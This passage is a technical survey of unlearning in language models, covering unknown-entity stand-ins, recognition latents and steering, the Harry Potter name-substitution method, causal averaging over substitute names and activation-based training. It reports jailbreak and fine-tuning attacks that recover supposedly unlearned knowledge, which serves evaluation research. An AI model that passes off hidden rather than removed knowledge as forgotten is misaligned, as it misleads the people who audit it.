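Ferrando and colleagues asked for three attributes of each player (birthplace, birthdate and teams) and up to six of each film (director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast). If $p$ were 0.1 for every attribute, the rule would mislabel 2.8% of unknown players as known, but 11.4% of unknown films. With more questions, an entity is less likely to be labelled "unknown" and more likely to be labelled "known".

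The reverse mistake, classing an entity the model knows slightly as unknown, is more worrying for unlearning. If the model gets each of three facts about a player right 30% of the time, it will get all three wrong $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$ of the time, and the player will be classed as unknown. Ferrando and colleagues accepted errors of both kinds because they only wanted a reasonable split of thousands of entities. A developer choosing a handful of stand-ins should ask more questions about each one and treat even one right answer as a sign that the model may know it.

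To measure $p$, the developer can ask the model the same questions about invented people of the same type and origin, then grade the answers against the real person's facts. If the model gives Wattenbach's birthplace for 8% of the invented Germans, then giving that town for Wattenbach is weak evidence that it knows where he was born.

Questions about an invented person have no correct answers to compare the model's with, but the developer can ask the same question several times. An answer that never changes suggests that the model knows of a real person with the same name, or that the name itself strongly hints at an answer. This is only a rough guide. In Brzezinka's Bielik study, agreement among five sampled answers separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, well below the AUROC obtained from the model's activations.

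The known and unknown names should also match in type, origin and length in tokens. Length matters because invented names tend to split into more tokens than famous ones, and a classifier can use that difference to tell them apart. In the Bielik study, token count alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with a score of 0.68 for the smaller models. For the later dataset, Brzezinka picked names so that token count did little better than chance, scoring 0.50 to 0.57. Some mismatches are unavoidable, since a big city's name may be a single token but an invented town's name can't be.

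Finally, researchers have to classify the replies, and careless methods give wrong counts. Brzezinka first searched the Bielik answers for six phrases typical of refusals. The only match was part of a song title, and the search missed both real refusals. Language models are better judges but need careful instructions. When Brzezinka had Claude Opus 4.8 grade answers for factual correctness, Claude marked about 88% of explicit refusals as correct, which made a model that often refused look well informed.

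Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, avoided this by first sorting replies into six categories, four of which count as abstaining: refusing outright, saying the entity doesn't exist, expressing uncertainty, and claiming to be unable to answer. Their automatic labels reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 on 574 replies that two people had also labelled.

### The recognition score

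Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia. They prompted Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and sorted the entities into known and unknown by the rule above. The unknown entities are therefore real ones that the model failed on. To find where in the model the two groups differ, they took the activation at the last token of each name, when the model has processed the whole name, and passed it through a sparse autoencoder.

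For each latent $j$, let $r_j$ be the share of names on which it fires, meaning that its value is above zero. The recognition score is

$$s_j = r_j^{\text{known}} - r_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

Suppose there are 200 known players and 200 unknown ones. A latent that fires on 150 of the known players and 10 of the unknown ones scores $0.75 - 0.05 = 0.70$. Another that fires on 12 known players and 106 unknown ones scores $0.06 - 0.53 = -0.47$. Yamashita and colleagues call latents that score above a fixed threshold $\tau$ known latents, and those that score below $-\tau$ unknown latents. Ferrando and colleagues flip the sign for unknown latents, so that a high score is good for both kinds.

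A latent might work for players and fail for cities. To find general ones, Ferrando and colleagues score each latent separately on the four types and keep the lowest score. In this invented example, they would choose latent B:

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

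They also exclude any latent that fires on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text. Generality matters for their claim that the model has one mechanism for all kinds of entity, but a developer who only wants to unlearn people could reasonably prefer latent A.

In Gemma 2 2B, scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26 and then level off. The most general latents are in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, with autoencoders from a different group, and found the same pattern.

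This fits their findings on how the model recalls a fact. Early attention steps combine the parts of a name at its last token. Later steps move facts from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These later steps put more weight on the name when the model knows the entity. When the researchers strengthened the unknown latent, that weight dropped, even for entities the model knew. The drop was significantly larger than for nine of ten random latents in Gemma 2 2B, and larger than for all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown latent outperformed only one of ten random latents, although the second-best unknown latent outperformed nine.

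The latents are barely correlated with how predictable a token is. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text because famous names are easy to predict from their opening, so the latents might only have been responding to how surprising a token is. No correlation between a latent and the predictability of its token was higher than 0.07.

They also tried 283 songs released after August 2024, too late to be in the training data of any of the three models. The table gives the share of songs on which each latent fired.

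| Latent | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 76% | 55% | 53% |
| Known | 13.4% | 22% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but in the Gemma models the unknown latent didn't fire on almost half the songs, perhaps because song titles are made of ordinary words. One latent gives very little evidence about a single name, so a developer shouldn't conclude that a target is still known because the latent fails to fire on it. A group of unlearned targets, however, should activate the latent about as often as a group of unknown entities does.

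### Steering the latents

Steering means adding a latent's direction to the activation while the model runs. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities while adding the unknown latent at roughly twice the length of the activation itself, and the model refused almost every one. As a baseline, they added ten random latents at the same strength. When they removed the unknown latent's direction from the weights, so that no layer could write to it, refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and strengthening the known latent did not reduce refusals in Llama.

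Steering can have erratic effects, as the model's replies about Barnhorst show. With no steering, the model gave his birthplace as Berlin, and at a strength of 100 it gave only Germany. From 200 to 400, it replied that it had no access to the information or could not find any. At 500 its reply described him as a professional soccer player, and at 800 it changed his name to Leo Barnhart. A strength in the range the researchers used can therefore produce a new fabrication instead of a refusal.

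### Unfamiliar by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) studies the same question with a different method. It breaks down the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are similar to latents, and traces which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt.

They found that features for the assistant role directly strengthen features for being unable to answer, and that features for names in general strengthen a feature for unknown names. By default, the model therefore treats every name as unfamiliar and every question as one it cannot answer. When the prompt contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar entities suppress these defaults and the model answers.

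The model sometimes suppresses its refusal when it shouldn't. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact in question, and the model then makes up an answer. Whether the model replies therefore depends partly on whether it recognises the name, which is separate from whether it has the answer.

An unlearning method that erases facts about King but leaves his name familiar would therefore put the model in the same position with King as with Karpathy. The model would then probably invent facts about King more freely than about Vasquez.

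The Michael Jordan example also shows where some guesses come from. When the model was asked which sport he plays, the answer "basketball" got support from features for Jordan and from the word "sport", which by itself promotes the names of sports. The model would have no such features for an unknown athlete, but the word "sport" would still promote those names, so the model can give a plausible answer about someone it has never encountered. This is another reason to measure lucky guesses.

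Anthropic's researchers chose examples where their tracing method worked, and they report many prompts where it did not. Their results are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the default mechanism on questions like these, but they don't show that every model has it.

### Refusing and fabricating

Models' responses to unknown names vary widely, even among models whose activations all distinguish unknown names from known ones. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes from the four Bielik models, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people. The models refused twice, hedged once, and made direct assertions in every other answer, although each model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly.

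The later study covers twelve models from four families, including the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Activations separated real from invented entities in every family, but Gemma-4-12B was the only model that refused on its own. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers about obscure Polish people and places. Gemma 2 2B falls between these two models. Che and Li found that its chat version abstained on 33% of 400 questions about unknown entities, and Galeone and colleagues found that it fabricated answers to about 70% of their questions about invented ones.

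Much of how a model treats unknown entities comes from fine-tuning, as Kang and colleagues' experiments would suggest. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples that encourage refusals, and Meta documents something similar for Llama 3.1. FAME shows that fine-tuning can also lead a model to make up answers. Savelli and colleagues fine-tuned a model on detailed answers about some of their invented actors, then asked it about others it had never seen. It said Monica Hughes was born in 1984, while the dataset has 1987, and it gave a German actor a full but incorrect street address in Berlin, including a postcode.

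The refusal rate also varies by entity type. Ferrando and colleagues excluded basketball players from one experiment because an earlier model, Gemma 2B, refused nearly every question about them but answered questions about the other types. A developer who used an unknown player to represent a forgotten film director would record a refusal where the retrained model might well have given a confident guess.

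A useful record therefore covers many matched names. For each question, it should give the share of names on which the model abstains and the distribution of its answers for the rest. Those answers are easy to neglect, but a mismatch like the one between Berlin and London would show up only in them.

### Whether the latents track knowledge

Ferrando and colleagues say the latents suggest a form of self-knowledge, in that the model detects whether it can recall facts about an entity. Later work mostly supports a weaker reading, that the model detects whether it has encountered the name before.

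In Brzezinka's Bielik models, recognition of famous athletes was near its ceiling at the smallest size, while knowledge about them kept growing with size. The activations of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, separated famous athletes from invented ones about as well as those of the largest, with 11 billion. A strict judge then checked five answers about each of the 42 famous athletes. The number of athletes each model got fully right rose with size from 0 to 2, 10 and 19. A more lenient judge gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. For example, the smallest model's activations mark Robert Lewandowski as known, but the model cannot reliably produce true statements about him.

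Familiarity can also be a matter of degree. In the later study, Brzezinka sorted 1,200 real Polish entities by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages and trained a classifier to score familiarity from activations. In models with extra training on Polish text, more popular entities tended to score higher, with an average rank correlation between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. The classifier could still separate real entities from invented ones in those models, but its scores barely tracked popularity. The correlation was 0.10 in one Mistral model and 0.28 in a version trained further on Polish text, so exposure to Polish text seems to be the cause. When unknown entities stand in for the forgotten state, "unknown" may therefore be the low end of a continuous scale in one model and closer to one of two categories in another.

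Che and Li (October 2026) tested whether Gemma 2 2B uses the latents that Ferrando and colleagues found. They first confirmed the original results. The known latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.87 and the unknown latent with 0.75, and steering with the unknown latent raised abstention from 33% to 79%. But steering pushes the latent far above any value it takes on real text. When they set the latent at the name's last token to a value near the top of its normal range, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A value beyond the normal range raised abstention by 12 points.

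They also swapped latent values between paired questions. The model abstained 27.7 points more often on questions about unknown entities than on matched questions about known ones. If the unknown latent accounted for this difference, copying its value from the unknown question into the known one should reproduce the difference, but it reproduced 12% of it. Copying the known latent's value reproduced 5%. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

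A test with alternative names supports the same conclusion. Each pair consisted of a common name and a rare one for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Across 500 pairs, the model answered questions 11.2 points more accurately when given the common name. Che and Li copied the known latent's value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, and accuracy did not improve. When they copied the whole activation at the same token, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, nearly all of the gain. So the activation at that token carried the information somewhere other than in the known latent.

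Broader directions did better than single latents, though not consistently. Che and Li computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for known entities from the average for unknown ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but resetting it on unknown entities removed only 7%. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% and resetting removed 61%. Several components in Llama may carry the same information, so the others make up for the loss of one.

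Results from steering with such directions also conflict. Brzezinka added a single familiarity direction at one layer of Gemma-4-12B, which raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100% and lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. When Galeone and colleagues added a comparable direction to Gemma 2 2B, the model refused less often. Amplifying a latent that fired on 88% of invented names and no real ones did not change refusals. These preprints use different models, questions and ways of building the direction, so it is hard to know which result is typical.

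A recognition latent is better evidence that a name is familiar to the model than that the model has any information about the person. Setting the latent to its "unknown" value does not by itself reproduce the model's state for an unknown person. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, find that models build specific representations even for entities they never saw in training, so "Jaime Vasquez" produces a particular activation that reflects whatever the two names suggest. A developer recording how the model treats unknown names should therefore save the full activations and the replies for many names, and use the latents as a summary of them.

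## Training the model to answer as if the name were another

A developer who knows how the original model treats an unknown name can train it to treat the target's name the same way. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) introduced the first version of this method, to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. At every word of the books, Eldan and Russinovich estimate what a model that had never read them would predict next.

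Gradient ascent cannot be used to answer that question, because it only lowers the probability of the true word. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives almost all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so pushing "Ron" down mostly promotes "Hermione". And if the books continue "Hello. My name is" with "Harry", penalising that word damages the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is". *ReLearn* (2025) describes the same substitution under negative preference optimization, where the model's second choice becomes its first and may be just as sensitive.

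### Harry becomes Jon

Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 passages from the Harry Potter books and had it list the expressions peculiar to the books and propose a neutral alternative for each. In the resulting dictionary of about 1,500 entries, Harry becomes Jon, Ron becomes Tom, Hogwarts becomes Mystic Academy and Quidditch becomes Skyball. They then ran the original model on the renamed text and used its predictions to construct the training labels.

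Renaming leaves plenty of clues behind, since a boy with a scar and a wand is recognisable under any name. To deal with these, Eldan and Russinovich made a *reinforced model* by training the original model further on the books. It drifts towards Harry Potter at the slightest hint, so the words it favours unusually strongly are the ones to avoid. They combine the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

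$$v_{\text{label}} = v(\phi(x);\theta_{\text{orig}}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v(x;\theta_{\text{reinf}}) - v(\phi(x);\theta_{\text{orig}})\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the renamed text, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $\alpha$ is 5. Suppose the original model, given the renamed text, scores "Ron" at 3 and "a" at 2, while the reinforced model, given the real text, scores them at 9 and 1. The score for "Ron" drops to $3 - 5\times 6 = -27$, and the score for "a" stays at 2. The highest-scoring token, in this case "a", becomes the label. The original model then trains on the unaltered books with these labels in place of the true next words. In one passage the label after "They directed their" is "gaze" instead of "wands".

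In a sentence such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the labels teach the model to have Harry introduce himself as Jon. Models trained this way did produce such inconsistencies. To prevent this, Eldan and Russinovich left repeated names out of the loss and lowered the scores of substitutes that had already appeared.

The training took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for Llama 2's pretraining. The evaluation used 300 prompts and scored the completions for familiarity with the books, counting a detail unique to the books five times as heavily as general wizardry. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Across seven standard benchmarks, the largest loss was 2.6 percentage points. Renaming without the reinforced model could reach the same familiarity score, but it lowered benchmark scores more. The reinforced model without renaming failed even on the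 question about Harry's best friends.

When asked who Harry Potter is, the unlearned model answered that he is a British actor, writer and director. A retrained model might well give a similar answer about an English-sounding name. It is less clear that the two models' probabilities would match. After "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. Labels that keep only the most likely token discard the original model's uncertainty, which could make the unlearned model more confident than the stand-in it was copying.

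Nobody had a Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter to compare with. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of what such a model would write. It trains a model with a separate component, called a sink, for Harry Potter knowledge, then switches the sink off and compares the model to one retrained without the books. The two matched on the paper's measures of forgetting. Given the opening sentence of the first book, about Mr and Mrs Dursley of Privet Drive, the model with its sink off continued with a coherent account of a city council meeting.

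### What stayed in the model

Eldan and Russinovich found some leaks themselves. The unlearned model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and gave "Mudblood" as the insult for wizards with non-magical parents. They thought the leaked knowledge was at the level of Wikipedia. They published the model and invited others to attack it.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the unlearned model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Jailbreak prompts raised its familiarity score only modestly, but fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books brought the score close to the original model's. On short trivia questions about Harry Potter, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. Lynch and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the answers to easy two-choice questions from the activations, and these worked equally well on both models.

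They suspect that the familiarity test favored the method, because a model scores high on it by writing text full of Harry Potter terms, which the labels train it not to do. The model had apparently learned to continue book-like passages blandly but could still give the facts when asked directly. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) found a larger change in a later audit, where overlap between replies and reference answers fell from 0.865 to 0.434. That score measures shared wording, so it can also fall because the model phrases its answers differently.

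Results in other languages also depend on the test. Lynch and colleagues translated the familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian, and the unlearned model was still less familiar with the books than the original model, though the original also did badly in these languages. But *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking in Russian who Harry Potter is brings out facts very easily. Its examples are basic facts, such as that J.K. Rowling created him, so both findings can be true.

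*PrivUn* (2026) applied the method to private data from emails and news, and compared the result with a retrained model. Direct questions recovered 14.53% of the private details before unlearning and 1.59% after it. Brief fine-tuning then raised the share to 66.71%. The same fine-tuning recovered 60.60% from the model without unlearning and 13.14% from the retrained model, so by this measure the method hid the data but removed none of it.

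Unlearning also damaged other knowledge. Lynch and colleagues found the Harry Potter model less familiar with English mythology, which a retrained model would have had no reason to forget. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) found that Harry Potter unlearning led to more blanks, vague inventions and people in the wrong roles on prompts about unrelated entities. Training a model to give generic continuations after some names evidently affects what it writes after others.

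### Wattenbach under twenty names

Liu and colleagues rebuilt the method around a narrower goal. Given a Wikipedia page about the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, the model should forget what the page says about him and remember everything else, including that his birthplace, Rantzau, is in Holstein. Name substitution suits this goal because it leaves the other names in the text unchanged. Their procedure handles the sentence "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of" as follows.

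1. Replace the name, giving "Paul Marston was born in 1819 in the town of".
2. Put the instruction "Complete the following passage about Paul Marston" in front, and record the original model's probabilities for the next token.
3. Wherever the text refers to the target by name, move any probability on "Paul Marston" back to "Wilhelm Wattenbach".
4. Repeat with 19 more names and average the 20 sets of probabilities.
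5. Fine-tune the model so that its probabilities after the *original* sentence approach this average, and do the same at every token of the page.

Step 2 includes the instruction because the renamed sentence may contradict facts the model has learned. If the substitute were Alan Turing, "born in 1819" would be false, and the model has to be prompted to keep using facts about Turing anyway. Omitting the instruction led to more fabrication and weaker resistance to attack.

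Step 3 prevents the confusion between Harry and Jon. Liu and colleagues tried leaving it out, using celebrities as substitutes to make the effect easy to see. When Donald Trump replaced the actress Dany Robin, the trained model answered a question about Robin's birth name with Trump's birth name.

The last step trains the model to bring its output closer to the averaged distribution by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Unlike Eldan and Russinovich's labels, the averaged distribution preserves the original model's uncertainty. Training on two GPUs took less than ten minutes on average.

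Liu and colleagues' theory allows substitutes the model knows, such as Turing, so their method is related to the unknown-entity stand-in but not the same. In practice the two are similar, because they found that lesser-known names worked better and had GPT-4 make up 20, among them Rudolf Engel, Amy Blackwood and Moshe Itzik. Real people surely have some of these names, but Llama 2 probably knows little about most of them.

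### The causal argument

Liu and colleagues use a causal model of how text is produced to explain why averaging over other people's facts should remove knowledge of Wattenbach. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the next word and $E$ the facts about the target. In our world $E$ has the value $e_0$, in which Wattenbach was born in 1819 in Rantzau. In other, imagined worlds $E$ has different values, such as one in which he was born in 1923 in New York.

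The facts influence both what people write about him and how the sentence continues. In causal language $E$ is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes $X$ and $Y$ go together beyond any direct effect of one on the other. Ordinary prediction includes its influence:

$$p(Y\mid X=x) = \sum_e p(Y\mid x,e)\,p(e\mid x)$$

Reading "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819" makes the real facts $e_0$ far more likely than any alternative, so the sum is nearly all Rantzau. Judea Pearl's backdoor formula gives the prediction that would result if somebody set the input by hand, so that it carried no information about the facts:

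$$p(Y\mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y\mid x,e)\,p(e)$$

The only change is from $p(e\mid x)$ to $p(e)$, which Liu and colleagues take to be uniform over the facts of all real people. They have no model trained in a world where Wattenbach came from New York, so they estimate its answers by name substitution, giving the original model the name of someone who did come from New York. Who's Harry Potter is the special case with a single $e$.

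The argument holds only if the input causes the output. In sentences that end with the name, the causation runs the other way, so Liu and colleagues suggest rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia, with the name first. The model forgot the real facts almost as well when they trained it on invented biographies of the targets, again with the names changed. A company could therefore make a model forget a person without handling that person's data again, which is attractive for erasure requests.

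Training this way doesn't ensure that the model forgets how to recall a target's name from a fact about the target. The test's instructions required every question about a target to include the target's full name, so nobody asked the unlearned model questions such as which historian was born in Rantzau in 1819.

The argument also holds the facts about all other entities fixed, which is harder to accept. If a page about Rantzau lists its famous natives, then the facts about Rantzau include facts about Wattenbach, and holding Rantzau's facts fixed preserves some of Wattenbach's. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues make this assumption explicit by restating the result as a prediction given the real facts about all other entities, but they don't remove it. The prior over Wattenbach's facts must still be uniform after taking those other facts into account. If those facts included a brother's birth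 in Rantzau, a uniform prior over birthplaces would be wrong. The error is probably small for obscure people with few connections, and Liu and colleagues excluded anyone whose page drew 2,000 or more views a month.

Even if both assumptions hold, the formula doesn't describe the retrained model. A retrained model is an ordinary predictor, so it would use $p(e\mid x)$, which keeps the hints in the name. The backdoor formula removes that link between the input and the facts, so it predicts a German historian's birthplace from the distribution of birthplaces over all people. Only six of the 20 names on the list look German, so averaging over them does not close the name gap.

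### Why averaging produces refusals

As a hypothetical example, suppose somebody asks for Wattenbach's birth year. For each substitute name, the original model gives a probability of 0.6 to a different year and 0.1 to "I don't know", with the rest spread thinly over other replies. Averaging over $N$ names divides each year's 0.6 by $N$ but keeps the probability of "I don't know" at 0.1.

| Names averaged | Each favoured year | "I don't know" | Most likely reply |
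|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | A year |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.10 | A year |
| 7 | 0.086 | 0.10 | "I don't know" |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.10 | "I don't know" |

The refusal becomes the most likely reply because it is the only one that all the names share. In general, this happens once $N$ exceeds the ratio of the two probabilities, here $0.6/0.1 = 6$.

Averaging makes the refusal the most likely answer only if the made-up answers differ. If four of the 20 names led to the same year, that year would average $4\times 0.6/20 = 0.12$, more than the refusal's 0.1. If the question were about his country of birth, the six German names might all give Germany, which would average 0.18. Averaging should therefore produce refusals more reliably for birth years and street addresses than for countries or professions. It also leaves the total probability of a made-up answer at 0.6. A chatbot that always gives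 its most likely reply would now refuse every time, but one that samples replies at random would still refuse only one time in ten.

Real models generate one token at a time, and most fabricated replies begin with something like "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in". The replies therefore share the same words at the point where the model would have to start refusing. Averaging doesn't flatten the probabilities for that opening, so the table can only be part of the explanation.

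Liu and colleagues varied the number of names, with 30 runs for each number, and found that both the averaged distribution and the model trained on it fabricated less as the number grew. This training used only Wikipedia text, with no examples of refusing, yet the behaviour carried over to questions. The model may have lost its confident associations with the name and responded as its chat training had taught it to for unfamiliar people.

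The answers to a question about Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist, historian and poet, show the difference. With Liu and colleagues' version of the Harry Potter method, the model's answer described him as a Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist and engineer who lived from 1684 to 1743. With their own method and one name, the answer described him as a Swiss-Italian physician and naturalist. With 20 names, the answer included an apology for not finding any information about him and a suggestion that the name might be misspelled.

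### The Wikipedia test

To compare unlearning methods on knowledge from pretraining, Liu and colleagues built Wikipedia Person Unlearning, a benchmark of 100 little-known people. GPT-4 wrote questions from each person's page, and the researchers kept the 476 that Llama 2 7B could already answer. A second set of 1,826 questions covers other things linked from the same pages, such as the town of Rantzau, and 493 more cover famous people. The researchers tested each method by using it to make the chat version of Llama 2 7B forget 2, 20 or all 100 people at once.

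They judged the unlearned model on five criteria: it should give no correct facts about the targets, answer other questions correctly, write sensible replies, admit ignorance instead of inventing facts, and resist attacks. Most of the scores came from word overlap and GPT-4's grades. The table shows three of the GPT-4 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Protects the facts | Quality of replies | Says information is unavailable |
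|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Instruction not to mention the targets | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Harry Potter method, reimplemented | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Liu and colleagues, one name | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Liu and colleagues, 20 names | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The version with 20 names does well in every column without using extra text to protect the model's other knowledge. The plain instruction looks equally good there, but it also made the model refuse unrelated questions. Under an attack that opened the prompt with up to 100 examples of questions answered normally, the instruction's forgetting score fell from 82.9 to 5.0 out of 100, while the score for 20 names stayed at about 86. A stronger attack, which searches for input vectors that make the model start its reply helpfully, lowered the 20-name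 score to 75.8.

Liu and colleagues write that their method answered over 90% of the questions by saying the information was unavailable, but the table gives 0.84. The difference may arise because their charts divide each score by the best method's. If the highest score were 0.88, for example, 0.84 would appear as 95. GPT-4 also classed 69% of gradient ascent's replies as saying the information was unavailable, which is odd because gradient ascent mostly produced gibberish. The Harry Potter row is not quite fair to Eldan and Russinovich, since the reimplementation leaves out their reinforced model.

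The refusals count as success only if forgetting means honestly admitting ignorance. On TOFU, using one replacement name brought the model closer to the retrained model than using 20 did. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) classes WHP+, Liu and colleagues' label for their one-name version, as *obfuscation* because it gives wrong answers. Its own method refused 92.72% of TOFU questions. But if the model invents careers for everyone it never knew, inventing one for Varchi too is consistent with having forgotten him.

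### In-context unlearning

Yamashita and colleagues defend the unknown-entity proxy partly by saying that recent studies use it widely. Of the two studies they cite, *Who's Harry Potter* uses the proxy, but *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) does not.

Pawelczyk and colleagues unlearn by changing only the prompt, not the model's weights. They first fine-tune a model to classify texts, for instance film reviews as positive or negative. To unlearn one review, they put it at the start of the prompt with the wrong label, add two to six other reviews with correct labels, and then ask about a new text. The wrong label is meant to cancel the extra confidence the model gained from training on that review. The method uses no name changes or unknown entities. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that the test measures text classification more than knowledge,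 and that prompting a model into errors isn't forgetting.

They also used real models as their reference, fine-tuning ten on different samples of the data so that each review was missing from some models' training data. They then tested whether an observer could tell the unlearned model's losses from those of models that had not seen the review. In a question-answering version with ten deletions, the observer correctly flagged 2.47% of cases before unlearning and 1.40% after, at a setting where guessing would flag 1%. Accuracy on other questions fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. So in-context unlearning shares the goal of imitating the retrained model, but it doesn't support the claim that an unknown entity can replace that model.

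### Later forms of substitution

Some newer methods keep the target's name and replace the facts. ReLearn trains the model on relevant, non-sensitive answers to give in place of the sensitive ones. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) uses a language model to write replacements for the sensitive parts of an answer, then uses a second prompt to check them. This check rejects replacements that paraphrase the original, add new facts or change the type of thing named. These rules keep the text plausible, but they don't require the replacement to match how the model would answer about a person it doesn't know.

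*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) redirects the target to a different entity and finds that popular substitutes of the same kind work best. For people, forgetting improved almost strictly with the substitute's fame, though even the video game Minecraft worked well as a replacement for a person. Liu and colleagues found the opposite. This may be because redirection needs a substitute the model has learned well enough to displace the target, whereas Liu and colleagues want a person with few facts to leak into the answers. A model that answers questions about Stephen King with details of another celebrity's life no longer reveals facts about King, but its answers are far too specific to pass for those of a model that was never trained on him.

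Fictional names are also used to check whether a model is suppressing knowledge. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) prepares comparison texts by plain string replacement, without a language model. It gives each name five substitutes, so Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden in one version and Marcus Cole in another, and all the other names change to match. Using five consistent sets of names makes it less likely that one unrepresentative name will skew the result. In a simpler version with one substitute per name, 11 of the 96 Harry Potter texts contained no name on the list and stayed unchanged.

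*Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) does not use a substitute name, so it avoids the need to find a matching stranger or check for namesakes. Its method, PERMU, disturbs the target's name in the input until the original model no longer recognises it and predicts mostly from grammar and context. Subtracting these predictions from the normal ones shows which tokens depend on recognising the target, and training makes those tokens less likely. But a scrambled "Wilhelm Wattenbach" may no longer look German, or even like a name, whereas the retrained model would still recognise the original as a German name.

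## Moving the target's activations towards those of unknown entities

Training on renamed text changes a model's predictions, but knowledge can remain in its activations, as it did in the Harry Potter model. Yamashita and colleagues train the activations directly, so that the target's name produces the same kind of activations as an unknown entity's name.

### Training on the name alone

The method starts from recognition scores, which compare how often a latent fires on known and on unknown names. Yamashita and colleagues compute these scores at every layer with published autoencoders. They count latents that score above 0.4 as known and those below −0.4 as unknown. Their known and unknown names all belong to people, so the latents can't simply be separating people from towns or films.

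The training text is the target's full name, with no sentence around it. The model reads "Stephen King", and the autoencoder turns the activation at the last token into a raw value $z_j$ for each latent $j$, before the step that sets weak values to zero. The loss for one layer is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{known}} \max(z_j + c,\, 0) \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{unknown}} \max(-z_j + c,\, 0)$$

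where $c$ controls how far the latents have to move, and equals 1 in all the reported experiments. Suppose a layer has one known latent at 2.0 and one unknown latent at −0.5. The known latent costs $2.0 + 1 = 3.0$ and the unknown latent costs $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$, for a total of 4.5. The known latent stops adding to the loss once it drops to −1, and the unknown latent stops once it climbs to +1. A loss of this shape, which slopes evenly down to zero and then stays flat, is a hinge loss. It gives training a definite end, which gradient ascent lacks.

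Training all the layers at once was unstable, so Yamashita and colleagues pick one layer at random, update the model on that layer's loss, and then pick again. A full run has 200 epochs of five steps each, which averages about 31 steps per layer for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

This loss only loosely matches their definition of forgetting. It never compares the target's activation with that of a substitute such as Jaime Vasquez, so unknown people influence it only through the choice of latents. It also has no term that protects the model's other knowledge.

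Until a latent reaches its limit, its part of the loss is a straight line, so it pushes on the activation with constant strength. The total push is

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = \sum_{\text{unknown}} w_j \;-\; \sum_{\text{known}} w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the encoder's weight vector for latent $j$ and the sums cover the latents still short of their limits. The direction is therefore much the same whoever the target is. It has no direct connection to Vasquez's language or sex, so in principle Wilhelm Wattenbach could become a stranger to the model and still look German, which is hard to achieve by training towards "Paul Marston". But it also has no direct connection to horror novels or Maine. If the facts about King disappear, they do so because the model looks up less about a name it no longer recognises.

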